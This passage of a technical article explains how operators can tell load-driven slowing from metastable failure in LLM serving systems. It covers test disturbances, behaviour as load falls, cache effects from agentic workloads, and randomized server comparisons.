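Adjusting for too many variables is also a mistake. Retries and cache misses help predict latency, but they are part of the feedback, so adjusting for them can remove the warning signal. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* that cache reuse is an outcome of the serving system, not a property of the workload. The analyst should adjust for the number of new sessions and the length of their tasks, and treat retries and cache misses as possible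 warning metrics.

### Small test disturbances

The most direct test is to cause a small disturbance and time how long the system takes to recover. An operator could send a batch of harmless requests or briefly pause one server. In the simple queue, a batch of 100 requests takes about two seconds to clear at 50 per cent utilisation, five at 80 per cent and 20 at 95 per cent. If the system takes much longer than expected for its load, this suggests that something else has weakened recovery.

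The operator needs to repeat the test when the system is busy. At 95 per cent utilisation, the backlog normally varies by about 20 requests, so the effect of adding a batch of 20 would be hard to see. Measuring the batch's initial effect to within 10 per cent would take about 100 tests, spaced far enough apart for the queue to recover. The operator should choose the times at random so that the tests do not always coincide with a daily peak. For AI agents, the test requests should have realistically long histories, or they will put too little pressure on the cache.

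A larger disturbance is easier to measure but may cause the failure it was meant to predict. In the retry model, the largest safe batch is 26 requests when fresh demand is 50 per second, but only one request when it is 82.5 per second. The safe size can also vary at a given load. In Huang and Liu's experiment, bursts of 11 and 13 additional sessions caused lasting failures, while one of 17 did not. It is safer to run the tests on an isolated copy of the service that receives a share of real traffic, though a copy may not reproduce feedbacks that involve the whole platform.

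A system that recovers quickly from a small disturbance may not recover from a large one. Zhang and Wang briefly raised demand to 1.5, 2 or 2.7 times capacity. All three language models they tested recovered from the smallest surge despite retries, two recovered from the middle one, and none recovered from the largest within 12 minutes.

### What happens when load falls

If load alone is causing the slowing, recovery should return to normal once demand falls and the backlog clears, though clearing it takes time even in a healthy system. In Zhang and Wang's largest pulse, the excess demand amounted to 182 seconds of work at full capacity. Fresh demand then left 40 per cent of capacity free, so the backlog should have cleared in about 455 seconds. Normal service returned after 480 to 540 seconds with retries and cancellation switched off, but did not return with retries on. Five minutes would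 have been too early to tell the two systems apart by checking for overload, because both would still have been overloaded.

Recovery overnight does not prove that the problem was ordinary load, because a very large drop in demand could end even a metastable failure. In the retry model, the failed state disappears below 25 fresh requests per second.

Huang and Liu lowered demand after their server had collapsed. Before the burst, the server received 0.04 new sessions per second. It had stayed healthy at that rate for 30 minutes in all ten earlier runs without a burst. After the collapse, the remaining work began to shrink only when the rate dropped below about 0.010 to 0.014 sessions per second. Even at 0.006, the remaining work shrank by only about 900 seconds of server time per hour, so 140 unfinished sessions, a typical number after a collapse, could take up to 12 hours to clear.

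This test mainly diagnoses a failure after it has happened. It can still prevent a wrong repair, since removing the trigger does not end a metastable failure. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair computer systems, includes such a failure. None of the agents identified how the trigger interacted with an underlying resource limit, although some occasionally fixed the problem.

### When demand, tasks and capacity change together

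AI agents make all four tests harder because their demand depends on how fast the platform answers. In the coding sessions studied in *CacheWise* (2026), the median rate of requests triggered by an agent's own tools was 20 times that of requests from users. An agent usually waits for one answer before sending its next request, so each session sends fewer requests when the platform slows down, and the total request rate can fall. The number of new sessions is a better measure of outside demand.

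The number of requests is also a poor measure of work. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million requests from a platform with over 10,000 graphics processors. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6 per cent of their daytime level, but processor utilisation fell only from 74.8 to 61.4 per cent. User-started tasks followed the working day and had a median input of 52,000 tokens per request. Automatically started tasks were spread more evenly and had a median of 27,400, so comparing day with night also means comparing different kinds of work.

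A change in the mix of tasks can cause a collapse. Huang and Liu kept the arrival rate constant but replaced short sessions with long ones after 30 minutes. In both runs without protective limits, the server entered the degraded state without a burst.

How long a request takes also depends on where the platform has stored the session's earlier results. In *Coda* (2026), the median start-up time for resuming a session was 0.32 seconds when those results were in the processor's fast memory and 8.8 seconds when the platform had to compute them again. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* that the main bottleneck shifts between requests, models and deployments, and that averages hide these shifts. If average latency recovers more slowly, the cause could be that a different component has become the bottleneck.

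If a model update reduces the simple queue's capacity from 100 to 90 requests per second while demand stays at 80, the relaxation time rises from 0.9 to 3.4 seconds. Automatic scaling can shorten it. If the server becomes twice as fast while utilisation stays at 95 per cent, the relaxation time halves, which could hide growing feedback from retries. Neither Huang and Liu nor Zhang and Wang tested automatic scaling. An autoscaler that relied on the incomplete token counter would also underestimate the load.

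Operators can avoid much of this confounding by randomly assigning new sessions to two groups of servers. Both groups would run the same model on the same fixed number of servers, but only one would, for example, limit retries. Demand and task mix would then be the same on average, so a lasting difference in recovery would come from the retries. Each group needs enough spare capacity to be safe without automatic scaling. This design can show whether a particular feedback currently affects recovery, but detecting a gradual loss of recovery still requires comparisons over time.

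### When slowing from load is a useful warning

Slowing can justify action even when load is the only cause. In the simple queue, raising utilisation from 95 to 99 per cent lengthens the relaxation time from 15.6 seconds to more than six minutes. Long waits cause time-outs, which can start the feedback that sustains a metastable failure. Before a failure, adding capacity or reducing demand helps whether or not retries add to the slowing.

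The cause matters more once the system has failed. Huang and Liu tested two interventions on seven groups of runs that had already collapsed. Limiting new sessions restored service in only one group, but pausing some of the sessions already under way restored it in all seven within about six minutes.

If capacity is known, utilisation gives the same warning about load as variance or autocorrelation, and is simpler to use. For AI agents, capacity is often uncertain because it depends on the cache. Huang and Liu's server could complete about 0.05 sessions per second with a working cache and 0.013 without one, so a demand of 0.035 sessions per second was 70 per cent of capacity with the cache and about 270 per cent without it. Slower recovery could reveal that the cache is becoming less effective while the official utilisation figure still looks safe.
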